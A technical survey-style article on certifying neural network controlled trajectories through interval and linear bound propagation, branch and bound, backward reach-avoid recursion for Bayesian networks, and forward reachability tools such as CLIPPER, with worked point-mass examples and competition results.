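# Bound propagation and backward recursion for certifying neural network trajectories

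## What it means to certify a trajectory

Certifying a trajectory means proving a statement about the whole run of a moving system that a neural network models or controls. An example is that a robot starting anywhere in a certain region reaches its goal within 50 steps without hitting anything. Testing the network on single inputs gives little information about where the system ends up, because each output becomes part of the next input and small errors can grow from step to step. One way to prove such statements is to combine bound propagation with backward recursion. Bound propagation encloses every output the network can produce in one step from a region of states. The recursion starts at the final time and chains these one-step bounds into a guarantee over many steps.

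### A point mass and an obstacle

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a simple benchmark that serves well as a running picture. A point mass slides on a plane like a puck. An obstacle lies directly between its starting place and its goal, so it has to go around. Four numbers describe the mass at one time step: two positions and two velocities. This list of numbers is the state, written $x$, and its length is the dimension $n$, here 4. The action $u$ is a force with two components, each between −1 and 1. With the authors' settings (time step 0.35, mass 5, friction coefficient 1), position $p$ and velocity $v$ along each axis change as follows:

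$$p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.35\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = 0.93\,v_k + 0.07\,u_k$$

A mass at position 1.00 with velocity −0.20, under a force of −1, moves to 0.93 in one step, and its velocity becomes −0.256. After the next step it is at 0.84. The force does not affect the position until the second step, so a mass that starts steering when it is already beside the obstacle will turn too late.

A policy is a rule that maps a state to an action. It can be a table, a formula or a neural network. The policy's action enters the equations of motion, which give the next state. That state goes back to the policy, so the policy and the equations form a closed loop. The resulting sequence of states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$ is a trajectory, and $N$ is the horizon.

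The mass must enter a goal set $G$ and stay in a safe set $S$ until then. Both sets contain full states, including velocities, so $G$ can limit the mass's speed on arrival as well as its position. Wicker and colleagues keep the two sets disjoint, so $S$ contains only safe states in which the mass has not yet arrived. Their reach-avoid specification holds for a trajectory if there is a step $k \le N$ with $x_k \in G$, and $x_j \in S$ for every earlier step $j$. After arrival the mass may do anything. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, require the system to stay out of the unsafe states at every step up to the horizon. Both definitions apply only at the time steps. A mass moving at speed 0.5 covers 0.175 units between two checks, so an obstacle thinner than that needs a safety margin.

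### Where the networks sit, and where chance comes in

In much of the literature, the equations of motion come from physics and only the policy is a neural network. Akinwande and colleagues call this a neural feedback system; other authors write "neural feedback loop". In other work, the equations are unknown, and a network trained on recorded motion replaces them. The policy can then still be simpler than a network. In their main experiments, Wicker and colleagues pair a learned model of the point mass with a table of actions. In further experiments, they replace the table with a small network, so both the model and the policy are neural. A proof about a learned model holds for the model, and its value for the physical system depends on how well the model matches that system.

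The equations above are deterministic, so a starting state and a policy fix the whole trajectory, which either meets the specification or doesn't. With random dynamics, the same start can lead to different trajectories, and the answer becomes a probability. Abate, Prandini and colleagues drew this contrast in 2008 in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*. Akinwande and colleagues consider a middle case, in which a disturbance can push the system anywhere within a fixed set but has no probabilities attached. The answer is then yes or no again, depending on whether the system meets the specification under the worst disturbance.

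A Bayesian neural network adds a source of randomness of its own. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. A Bayesian one has a probability distribution over the weights, the posterior, which training infers from data. Where the data are thin, networks drawn from the posterior tend to disagree about the next state, and the spread of their predictions measures how little the model knows there. In the model of Wicker and colleagues the next state is the output of a network with randomly drawn weights, plus Gaussian noise:

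$$x_{k+1} = f^{w}(x_k, u_k) + \text{noise}, \qquad w \sim \text{posterior}$$

New weights are drawn from the posterior at every time step, following common practice. Suppose half of the posterior probability is on networks that predict that the mass moves slightly left at each step, and half on networks that predict that it moves slightly right. With one draw per trajectory, the mass drifts steadily to one side, but with fresh draws the moves largely cancel. The mathematical advantage of fresh draws is that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action, a property the backward recursion relies on.

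The reach-avoid probability of a starting state is the probability that its trajectory meets the specification. For a Bayesian network, no formula gives this probability exactly, so the practical aim is to find a provable lower bound.

### What a hundred good runs prove

The usual way to check a controller is to run it. Suppose that 100 simulated runs from random starting states all reach the goal safely. If the true failure rate were 3%, this would still happen with probability $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. At 95% confidence, the runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

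Those figures are also averages over the starting states, and failures can cluster. If the policy always fails from one patch that makes up 1% of the starting region, 100 random runs all miss the patch with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The tests then record no failures, even though the mass crashes every time it starts in the patch. Determinism doesn't help much, since one run shows the outcome only for its own starting state.

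Engineers still use simulation because formal verification of a complex autonomous system may be impossible and real-world tests during development may be dangerous, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*. They can treat the system as a black box and use simulation to search for a failure, find the most likely failure or estimate the failure rate. Searching for a failure is called falsification, and it can produce a counterexample but never a proof of safety. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find that falsification needs fewer assumptions than verification and scales better to realistic settings. They report that methods that push whole sets of states through the dynamics have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as double integrators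 (a mass driven by its acceleration), quadrotors and simplified cars, so proofs are not yet available for many robots.

### Bounds that err on one side only

A proof has to cover a region containing infinitely many states. Goubault and Putot (2019) note in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* that one generally cannot compute the exact set of reachable states for nonlinear systems. Verifiers therefore compute sound bounds instead, which hold for every case they cover but may be loose.

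The point mass shows how a loose enclosure can prevent a proof. Suppose it starts between positions 0.90 and 1.00 along one axis, with a velocity between −0.30 and −0.20, heading toward an obstacle. The policy brakes with force $u = -4v - 0.6$, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6 on this region. A verifier that keeps only this range of forces finds that after two steps the position lies between 0.702 and 0.880. The exact range is 0.712 to 0.870, which is narrower because the mass brakes harder when it moves faster, and the verifier ignores this relationship. If the obstacle extends up to 0.65, the enclosure is clear of it and the proof succeeds. With an obstacle that extends up to 0.705, the proof fails because the enclosure overlaps the obstacle, although no trajectory touches it. The verifier then gives no answer, but it makes no false claim of safety.

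The enclosure in this example is an over-approximation: it contains every state that the mass can reach, and possibly some that it cannot. An under-approximation contains only states in the true set, but may miss some. Which one is needed to certify a claim depends on the direction of the computation. For sets computed forward from the start, an over-approximation can certify both that the system avoids an obstacle and that it reaches a goal. For sets computed backward from a target, certifying avoidance requires an over-approximation, while certifying arrival requires an under-approximation. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) explains that the difference arises because bounds on the policy network give a range of possible actions at each state. A state counts as dangerous if some action in the range leads into the obstacle, but it counts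 as good only if every action in the range leads to the goal.

| Computed quantity | Needed for a safety claim | Needed for a goal claim |
|---|---|---|
| States reachable from the start | Over-approximation that misses the unsafe set at every step | Over-approximation that lies inside $G$ at some step |
| States that lead to a target set | Over-approximation for the unsafe set, containing no starting state | Under-approximation for $G$, containing every starting state |
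| Probability from a starting state | Upper bound on entering the unsafe set | Lower bound on reaching $G$ |

A reach-avoid probability counts a collision before arrival as a failure, so one lower bound on it covers both reaching the goal and avoiding collisions on the way. A certified value of 0.7 at a state means that the model succeeds from there with probability at least 0.7; the true probability could be 0.95. A bound of 0 is also sound but useless, since every probability is at least 0.

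### Three meanings of "backward"

The literature uses "backward" for operations that have little in common.

Some backward calculations take place inside a single evaluation of the network, so they do not move through time. CROWN, a standard method that bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its input, starts at the output layer and works back through the layers to the input. It does not invert the network, which would be much harder. Rober and colleagues point out that ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so an output of zero is compatible with infinitely many inputs, and that weight matrices often have no inverse.

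"Backward" can also mean working backward in time from a target set, finding the states that enter it one step later, then the states that enter those, and so on. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, show that "backward reachable set" can refer either to the states that a controller can steer into the target or to the states that cannot avoid it. When the policy is already fixed, *backprojection set* is the clearer term, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) defines it as the set of all states that lead to the target in exactly a specified number of steps. For systems with disturbances, Akinwande and colleagues also distinguish the states that may reach the target from those that must.

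Trajectories from the upper part of the starting region pass above the obstacle in the middle of the point mass's path, and the others pass below it. A forward computation that encloses all reachable states in a single convex shape also covers the obstacle, so the safety proof fails. In an example with this geometry from Rober and colleagues, the backprojection sets of the obstacle do not touch the starting region, so the backward proof succeeds.

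The remaining meaning is probabilistic and is calculated backward in time. Each state is assigned its probability of success from that time onward. At the final time, this probability is 1 inside $G$ and 0 elsewhere. At each earlier time, it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if a state leads with probability 0.5 to a state whose success probability is 0.8, and otherwise into the obstacle, its own success probability is 0.4. Working backward helps with Bayesian networks because each step starts from definite states and uses the probabilities just calculated. Going forward, the first prediction is already a distribution with no closed formula, and the network would have to take that distribution as its next input.

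In practice, one operation is often a step within another. Rober and colleagues use CROWN's layer bounds within a computation that moves sets backward through time. Wicker and colleagues divide the state space into small boxes and, for each box and time step, bound where the network can send it. Both methods work backward through time, while the network still maps inputs to outputs.

### Where the combination came from

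The oldest technique involved is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound so that the result encloses every possible answer. *Reachability computation with hybrid dynamical systems* (Ramdani, 2017) traces its use for guaranteed solutions of differential equations to Moore's 1966 work.

The probabilistic recursion comes from control theory. In *Reachability Analysis for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, Amin, Abate and colleagues recast safety verification as an optimal control problem. In a fuller 2008 treatment, Abate and colleagues proved that a backward recursion yields the probability of staying in a safe set, and that dynamic programming (solving the last step first and reusing the answer for the step before) finds the policy that maximizes this probability. Their test case was a building in which at most one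 room can be heated at a time. *Verification of discrete time stochastic hybrid systems* (2010) extended the recursion to reach-avoid problems, in which the system must also reach a goal.

Network certification developed separately. Two methods from 2018, AI2 by Gehr and colleagues and interval bound propagation by Gowal and colleagues, bound a network's output over a region of inputs, for example to check whether a slight change to an image can alter its label. According to Manganaris and colleagues, other researchers began that same year to enclose a controller network's outputs in boxes and pass the boxes to existing reachability tools, but the errors compounded quickly from step to step. In 2020 Wicker and colleagues extended bound propagation to single predictions of Bayesian neural networks.

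A year later, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) placed those one-step bounds inside the reach-avoid recursion. This extended certificates for Bayesian networks from a single input and output to a trajectory. The 2023 paper with the point mass extended the method's tools for choosing actions. Work on backprojection sets has continued in parallel, at first mostly for linear dynamics. In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published over- and under-approximations of these sets for nonlinear dynamics, and an algorithm that combines forward and backward sets.

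## Bounding a network's output over a region of inputs

Bounding a single step starts with a region of network inputs, usually a box, which gives each input its own interval. The weights are fixed here; a Bayesian network needs further bounds.

### Intervals, one layer at a time

A network alternates between affine layers and activation functions. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$. The activation function then transforms each resulting number $z$, called a neuron's pre-activation, separately. ReLU, for example, outputs $\max(z, 0)$.

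Interval bound propagation carries a lower number $l$ and an upper number $u$ for each neuron. For an affine layer it helps to describe each interval by its centre $c = (l+u)/2$ and its radius $r = (u-l)/2$. The layer's outputs then have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. They appear because each input may move in whichever direction pushes the output further out. In the braking example, where $u = -4v - 0.6$, the velocity has centre −0.25 and radius 0.05, so the force has centre 0.4 and radius 0.2.

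The activation functions ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so their minimum and maximum over an interval $[l, u]$ lie at its ends. Applying such a function $\sigma$ to the interval therefore gives $[\sigma(l), \sigma(u)]$.

Both rules are exact for a single neuron, but chaining them introduces error, as it did for the braking mass when the verifier kept only the range of forces. Substituting the formula for the force into the equation for the next velocity avoids this error and gives $0.65v - 0.042$, which depends only on $v$. Linear bound propagation makes this kind of substitution possible for a whole network.

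### Lines instead of numbers

An affine layer is already linear, so a verifier can substitute it without any loss. A ReLU is harder because its graph has a bend at zero. If $l \ge 0$, the neuron passes its input on unchanged, and if $u \le 0$ its output is zero, so in both cases it behaves linearly over the region and counts as stable. An unstable neuron has $l < 0 < u$, and two lines enclose it:

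$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

Back-substitution combines these lines into a bound on the output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLUs and the verifier wants a lower bound. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight by its lower line. Where the weight is negative it uses the upper line, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. What remains is linear in the pre-activations of that layer, and those are an affine function of the layer before. The verifier inserts that function, replaces the next set of ReLUs by lines, and continues until only the network's input is left:

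$$y \;\ge\; a^{\top}x + d \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the box}.$$

To compute a numerical lower bound on $y$, the method sets each input to its lower end where its coefficient is positive and to its upper end where its coefficient is negative. The upper bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

CROWN is this procedure for ordinary layered networks. DeepPoly, published separately, is mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. LiRPA (linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis) extends the procedure to any calculation made of elementary steps, provided each step can be bounded above and below by a line or plane. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, gives such bounds for sines and products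 as well as activations. For instance, the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at least their sum minus 1 and at most either number. For a moving system, the verifier can therefore treat the policy and the equations of motion as one function from state to next state, and bound that function directly.

*DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) allows the input region to be a convex polytope instead of a box. It writes each point in the polytope as a weighted average of the corners, then adds the matrix of corners to the network as a first layer and treats the weights as the input. A linear function of these weights reaches its minimum when all the weight is on one corner, so the final minimization is still easy.

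### One small network, bounded twice

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

It computes the absolute value of $x$, so the true range of $y$ is $[0, 1]$.

With interval bounds, the pre-activations $x$ and $-x$ both range over $[-1, 1]$, so each ReLU output lies in $[0, 1]$ and their sum lies in $[0, 2]$.

With lines, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both neurons, so the upper line is $\tfrac12(z+1)$. Substituting the pre-activations gives

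$$y \;\le\; \tfrac12(x+1) + \tfrac12(-x+1) = 1.$$

The $x$ terms cancel. Using the same slope for both neurons gives the lower bound $y \ge \alpha x - \alpha x = 0$. The linear bounds are therefore $[0, 1]$, which is exact.

An output of 2 would require both hidden neurons to equal 1, which means $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ at once. The interval method allows this because it keeps only a separate range for each neuron after the first layer, which loses the fact that both neurons depend on the same $x$. The pairs of values that can occur form an L, because one neuron is always zero while the other runs from 0 to 1. The interval method replaces this L with the full square. Linear bounds keep each neuron's limits as expressions in $x$ until the end, so $x$ terms with opposite signs can cancel.

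Interval bounds also depend on how one writes the function. The network $-x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ computes the same absolute value, and its interval bound is $[-1, 3]$.

### What the tighter bound costs

An interval pass does two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Li and colleagues say a single back-substitution takes about as long as the gradient calculation used in training. But the lines for an unstable neuron require its $l$ and $u$, and the tightest way they describe to find these is another back-substitution, starting from that neuron's layer. Full CROWN therefore runs one back-substitution from every layer.

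For a network with $L$ weight matrices of size $m \times m$, the interval pass takes about $2Lm^2$ multiplications, and back-substitution from every layer takes about $L(L-1)m^3$. With $L = 4$ and $m = 100$, these counts are 80,000 and 12 million. A graphics processor does most of this work in parallel, so the gap in running time is smaller than the gap in multiplications. A verifier can also take the intermediate ranges from an interval pass and back-substitute only from the output. The resulting bounds are still sound, but the intermediate ranges are wider, which puts the upper lines further from the ReLUs.

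### Adjusting slopes and splitting cases

In the small network, equal slopes gave the exact lower bound. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the bound on $y$ is $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x$, whose minimum over the box is $-|\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|$. Slopes of 1 and 0 therefore give −1. α-CROWN treats the slopes as parameters and improves them by gradient ascent on the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time.

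Adjusting the slope of the lower line cannot remove all the looseness, because the upper line is fixed. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers as $\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so does the maximum, but the upper line gives a bound of $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12$, which reaches 1.5. Branch and bound removes this error by splitting the problem into two cases. When $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, the ReLU returns its input unchanged and the network computes $x_1$. Otherwise, the ReLU returns 0 and the network computes $x_2$. Both are at most 1, which proves that the maximum is at most 1.

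| Method | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on $[-1,1]$ | $x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on $[0,1]^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| Linear bounds after one split | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

Splitting a neuron adds a constraint, such as $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, that plain back-substitution cannot use beyond that neuron. Earlier verifiers passed such constraints to linear programming solvers, which are slow and hard to run on graphics processors. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the constraints into the bound itself.

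For example, in the absolute-value network, the first neuron equals $x$ in the case $x \ge 0$. If the second neuron's lower line has slope 0, the bound is $y \ge x$, and its minimum over the whole box is −1, even though this case contains no negative $x$. Since $x \ge 0$ in this case, subtracting $\beta x$ for some $\beta \ge 0$ can only lower the right-hand side, so $y \ge x - \beta x$ is still true. Choosing $\beta = 1$ raises the minimum over the box from −1 to 0. Shrinking the box would also work here, but in a larger network the boundary between two cases usually cuts across the box at an angle or with bends, so no smaller box matches the case.

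Wang and colleagues optimise a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$ for each split neuron, together with the slopes. If a case's constraints contradict each other, the bound can rise without limit, so the verifier can discard the case. On a common set of image-classifier problems, their method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

These pieces make the verifier complete for ReLU networks, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. The splitting must end because a network has finitely many neurons. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is linear within each case and the optimised bound is exact, so if the bound violates the property, a real input does too. But there can be up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ unstable neurons. The exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance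 in polynomial time.

For systems with few state variables, splitting the input box is often better. Each half has narrower ranges, so fewer neurons are unstable and the lines bounding the remaining unstable ones fit more closely. If the property holds with some margin, repeated halving eventually proves it. Li and colleagues describe two ways to choose the cut. The first halves the longest side of the box. The second halves the side with the largest product of width and coefficient size in the linear bound just computed, since that input influences the bound most. They usually prefer the second, though it does not always help.

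### The verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN (also written alpha-beta-CROWN) packages all of this in one program. In the control workflow of the tutorial, it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If that fails, it tries a single round of bound propagation, and only then starts to branch. It can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. If the time limit passes first, the result is inconclusive.

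An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) explains that, to keep the comparison fair, the tools run on hardware of equal cost and participants fix their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

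α,β-CROWN won the main track in 2026 with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its two developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines several of the methods above with its own branch-and-bound solver. PyRAT came third with 1,814 points. The winning team had proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although every team could tune its tool to the problem types.

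One entry, SuperSimple, gives a rough measure of what branching adds. It is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and never branches. It proved 544 properties, a little over a quarter of the winner's total. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain bound propagation because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and three image benchmarks omitted problems that CROWN could solve alone. Its search for counterexamples did far better, finding 1,007.

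Branching also leaves some questions unresolved. For another benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to certify. With 1,000 seconds per question, 2,994 questions remained open, including 14% of those about one network.

The competition's control problems are much smaller. One benchmark, cersyve, contains networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and states of two to six variables. The tools must show, for every state in a bounded region, that a learned safety certificate respects the constraints and that the next state stays in the certified set. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor with a six-dimensional state. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network. Both benchmarks ask for proofs about a single step, and the tools are less mature over many steps.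 In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) find that closed-loop verifiers cannot yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems.

The results also show that a sound method does not guarantee a correct program. The scorers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Part of the difficulty is that the theorems assume exact real numbers, while the tools and networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can change the answer in cases very close to the boundary. PyRAT accounts for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

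### What no fixed relaxation can do

A more ingenious network or a better enclosure might seem to make branching unnecessary. Several theorems limit this hope, and their conditions matter.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that if a network maps two different inputs to the same output, some box strictly between them has an interval bound containing that output. They apply this to three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the network's output should be negative, positive and negative. If the output has the right sign everywhere within distance 1 of each point, it must be zero at −1 and 1, where the regions meet. By the theorem, some interval strictly inside $(-1, 1)$ then has a bound that includes zero, although the true output there is always positive. Intervals therefore cannot prove all the required signs for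 any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, even though a network with one hidden layer can get every sign right.

This result requires proofs for every radius below 1, up to the edge of each region. For networks with a single hidden layer, the limit also applies to smaller regions. Mirman and colleagues consider points two units apart with target outputs that alternate between +1 and −1. They show that intervals cannot prove the correct sign within a radius $\rho \le 1$ of every point if there are $\lceil 2/\rho \rceil + 5$ or more points. For a radius of 0.5, the threshold is nine points.

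Baader and colleagues report that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true range on every box in the region. So although no network has exact interval bounds for the absolute value, some have bounds as close to exact as desired. The theorem proves that these networks exist, but not that training will find them.

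Linear bounds improve on intervals, but mainly for functions of one variable. For monotone piecewise linear functions of one variable, interval bounds can be exact if the network is written suitably. CROWN's linear bounds can also be exact for convex functions such as the absolute value. This advantage ends with two variables, where Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has exact bounds on every box under any convex enclosure that treats neurons one at a time. Their result includes the triangle relaxation, the tightest enclosure of that kind, which combines the upper line with both extreme lower lines.

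Treating several neurons jointly gives exact bounds for the maximum, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that it does not do so for networks in general. In the absolute-value network, the possible pairs of hidden-neuron values $(h_1, h_2)$ form an L, and the smallest convex shape containing it is a filled triangle. The triangle includes $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which no input produces. Suppose later layers compute $|h_1 - \tfrac12| + |h_2 - \tfrac12|$. This is never below ½ on the L, but it is 0 at that point. A convex enclosure that handles the layers separately cannot exclude the point, so its lower bound is off by ½, and multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error to 500.

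The general theorem allows much stronger enclosures. The verifier may compute the best convex enclosure of every block of layers up to a fixed fraction, below 1, of the network's depth. For any such fraction, any convex polytope of inputs and any error size, some ReLU network still has a computed bound that is off by at least that error. Versions of the result hold for sigmoid and tanh networks, and the authors formalised all their proofs in the proof checker Lean. The bad network is chosen after the enclosure method is fixed, so the theorem does not imply that a particular trained controller will have loose bounds.

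Branch and bound avoids the theorem's limit because it splits the region. Splitting the absolute-value network's input region at $x = 0$ separates the two arms of the L. Each arm is a straight segment and therefore convex, so the false point disappears. Mao and colleagues also show that, in the worst case over the order of splits, the best layer-by-layer joint enclosure never needs more pieces than a one-neuron enclosure, and in one construction it needs exponentially fewer. But each of its bounds takes far more computation, so the proof may not be faster.

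## Carrying bounds forward in time

The most direct way to certify a run is to follow it from the start. A verifier encloses every state that the system can reach after one step, takes this enclosure as the new starting region, and repeats until the final time. Let $F$ be one step of the closed loop, with policy and equations of motion combined. The exact reachable sets $R_k$ and the computed boxes $B_k$ satisfy

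$$R_{k+1} = F(R_k), \qquad B_{k+1} \supseteq F(B_k), \qquad B_0 \supseteq R_0,$$

so every $B_k$ contains $R_k$.

For the braking mass, the first box has positions from 0.795 to 0.930 and velocities from −0.237 to −0.172, and the second box gives the exact range of positions. The verifier gets this result only if it bounds the policy and the equations of motion together, because keeping only the range of forces would widen the second box. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* criticises earlier tools for keeping only that range, and instead inserts linear bounds on the policy into the equations of motion. Combined with dividing the starting region into pieces, this approach gave sets five times tighter than the best earlier method, in 1/150 of the time.

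The verifier then checks the boxes against the specification. To prove arrival, it must find a step at which the whole box lies inside $G$. This is stricter than the specification requires, since each trajectory may arrive at a different step. Suppose objects start anywhere in an interval of length 1 and move 0.3 to the right at each step, toward a goal of length 0.5. Every object lands in the goal at some step, but the full interval is too long to fit inside it. Cutting the interval into five pieces of length 0.2 lets the verifier prove arrival, because each piece fits inside the goal at some step.

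### The wrapping effect

Boxes can overestimate the set of reachable states even without a network. Suppose the state has two variables and each step rotates it by 45° around the origin. A square centred at the origin becomes a diamond after one step, and the smallest box around the diamond is wider than the square by a factor of $\sqrt2$. No trajectory reaches the corners of this box, but the next step rotates them too, and the next box has to enclose them.

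| Step | Width of the exact set | Width of the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 |

After eight steps the exact set has returned to its start, while the box is 16 times too wide. This growth, called the wrapping effect, follows from the interval rule $r' = |W|\,r$, since all four entries of $|W|$ are $1/\sqrt2$ here. Smaller steps widen the box more over a full turn, by a factor of about 200 for steps of 10° and approaching $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the step size goes to zero.

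Stability doesn't prevent the effect. If each step also shrinks the state by 20%, after eight steps the exact set is 0.17 times its original width, but the box is 2.7 times the original width. The braking mass avoids the effect because no coefficient in its closed loop is negative. The state with the lowest position and velocity therefore stays lowest in both, so each end of each interval belongs to a real trajectory.

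With a neural network in the loop, a wider box also makes more neurons unstable and moves the bounding lines further from the activation functions, so error at one step increases the error added at the next.

Dividing the starting region tightens the bounds, but slowly. In the rotation example, replacing the one square with 100 small ones reduces the final width from 16 to 2.5. Other shapes can avoid the problem. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments, and rotating the segments rotates the set exactly. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved generalisation.

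### Keeping the starting state in the formula

Another remedy is to keep the state as a formula in the starting state and insert the starting box only at the end. After eight rotations by 45°, for example, the formula is $x_8 = x_0$, so the verifier gets the exact answer.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues call the box-by-box method concrete. Their symbolic method instead joins all $N$ copies of the policy and the equations of motion into one graph, then bounds $x_k$ between linear functions of the starting state and the disturbance at each step. Terms from different time steps can then cancel, as terms from different neurons do within one network.

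The symbolic method still needs boxes, so loose boxes weaken its bounds too. The lines around an activation function depend on the range of its input, which the tool gets from a concrete pass. Suppose the starting square reaches from −1 to 1, and a ReLU acts on one of the rotating variables at step 8. The input never exceeds 1, but the box allows anything from −16 to 16. The upper line is then $\tfrac12(z+16)$, which equals 8.5 at $z = 1$, where the ReLU equals 1.

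The graph also grows with every step. Akinwande and colleagues report that earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak could unroll at most three control steps for a car controller that works from images. Their own tool runs the concrete method by default and uses the symbolic one only for steps where a check fails.

### Splitting a run in the middle

That tool is CLIPPER, published in September 2026. It applies branch and bound to the whole unrolled graph and can split either a neuron in any copy of the policy or a state variable at any time step.

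Suppose CLIPPER splits the range of a car's heading at step 15. Every trajectory passes through one of the halves at that step, so proofs for both halves cover all trajectories. For each half, the tool restarts the concrete pass at step 15, which makes the later boxes narrower and the linear bounds fit more closely. A verifier for a single network can split its input region but has no intermediate states to split.

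CLIPPER splits the node with the largest gradient, which measures how strongly the current bound depends on that node. In a test with 96 pieces, splitting states at any step made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting region, but took 15% to 25% longer. The states had four and six variables, so the sides of the boxes were only about 8% shorter on average.

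The equations of motion also need linear bounds. A car's equations contain terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER computes lower and upper values for the whole term on a grid of points, chosen so that interpolating between them encloses the term. It then lowers one plane until it lies below all the lower values and raises another until it lies above all the upper values. Gradient steps then improve the slopes, as in α-CROWN. In one test, bounding the cosine and the product separately gave a set 3.3 times smaller but took 88 seconds instead of 12.

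On the control benchmarks described next, CLIPPER never split a neuron. The controllers are small, and most of the error came from the equations of motion. In one network with 500 neurons, only seven were unstable in the first pass. The benchmarks therefore test state splitting but not its combination with neuron splitting.

### Twelve instances in discrete time

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify moving systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues used the nine that CLIPPER supports. These nine make 12 instances because one system has three controllers and another has two.

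The competition treats motion as continuous. For their comparison, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the differential equations with forward Euler steps, in which the state moves in a straight line for a fixed time:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \delta\,\bigl(f(x_k) + B\,u(x_k) + \epsilon_k\bigr).$$

Here $\delta$ is the time step, $f$ the system's own motion, $B$ the effect of the control $u$, and $\epsilon_k$ a bounded disturbance.

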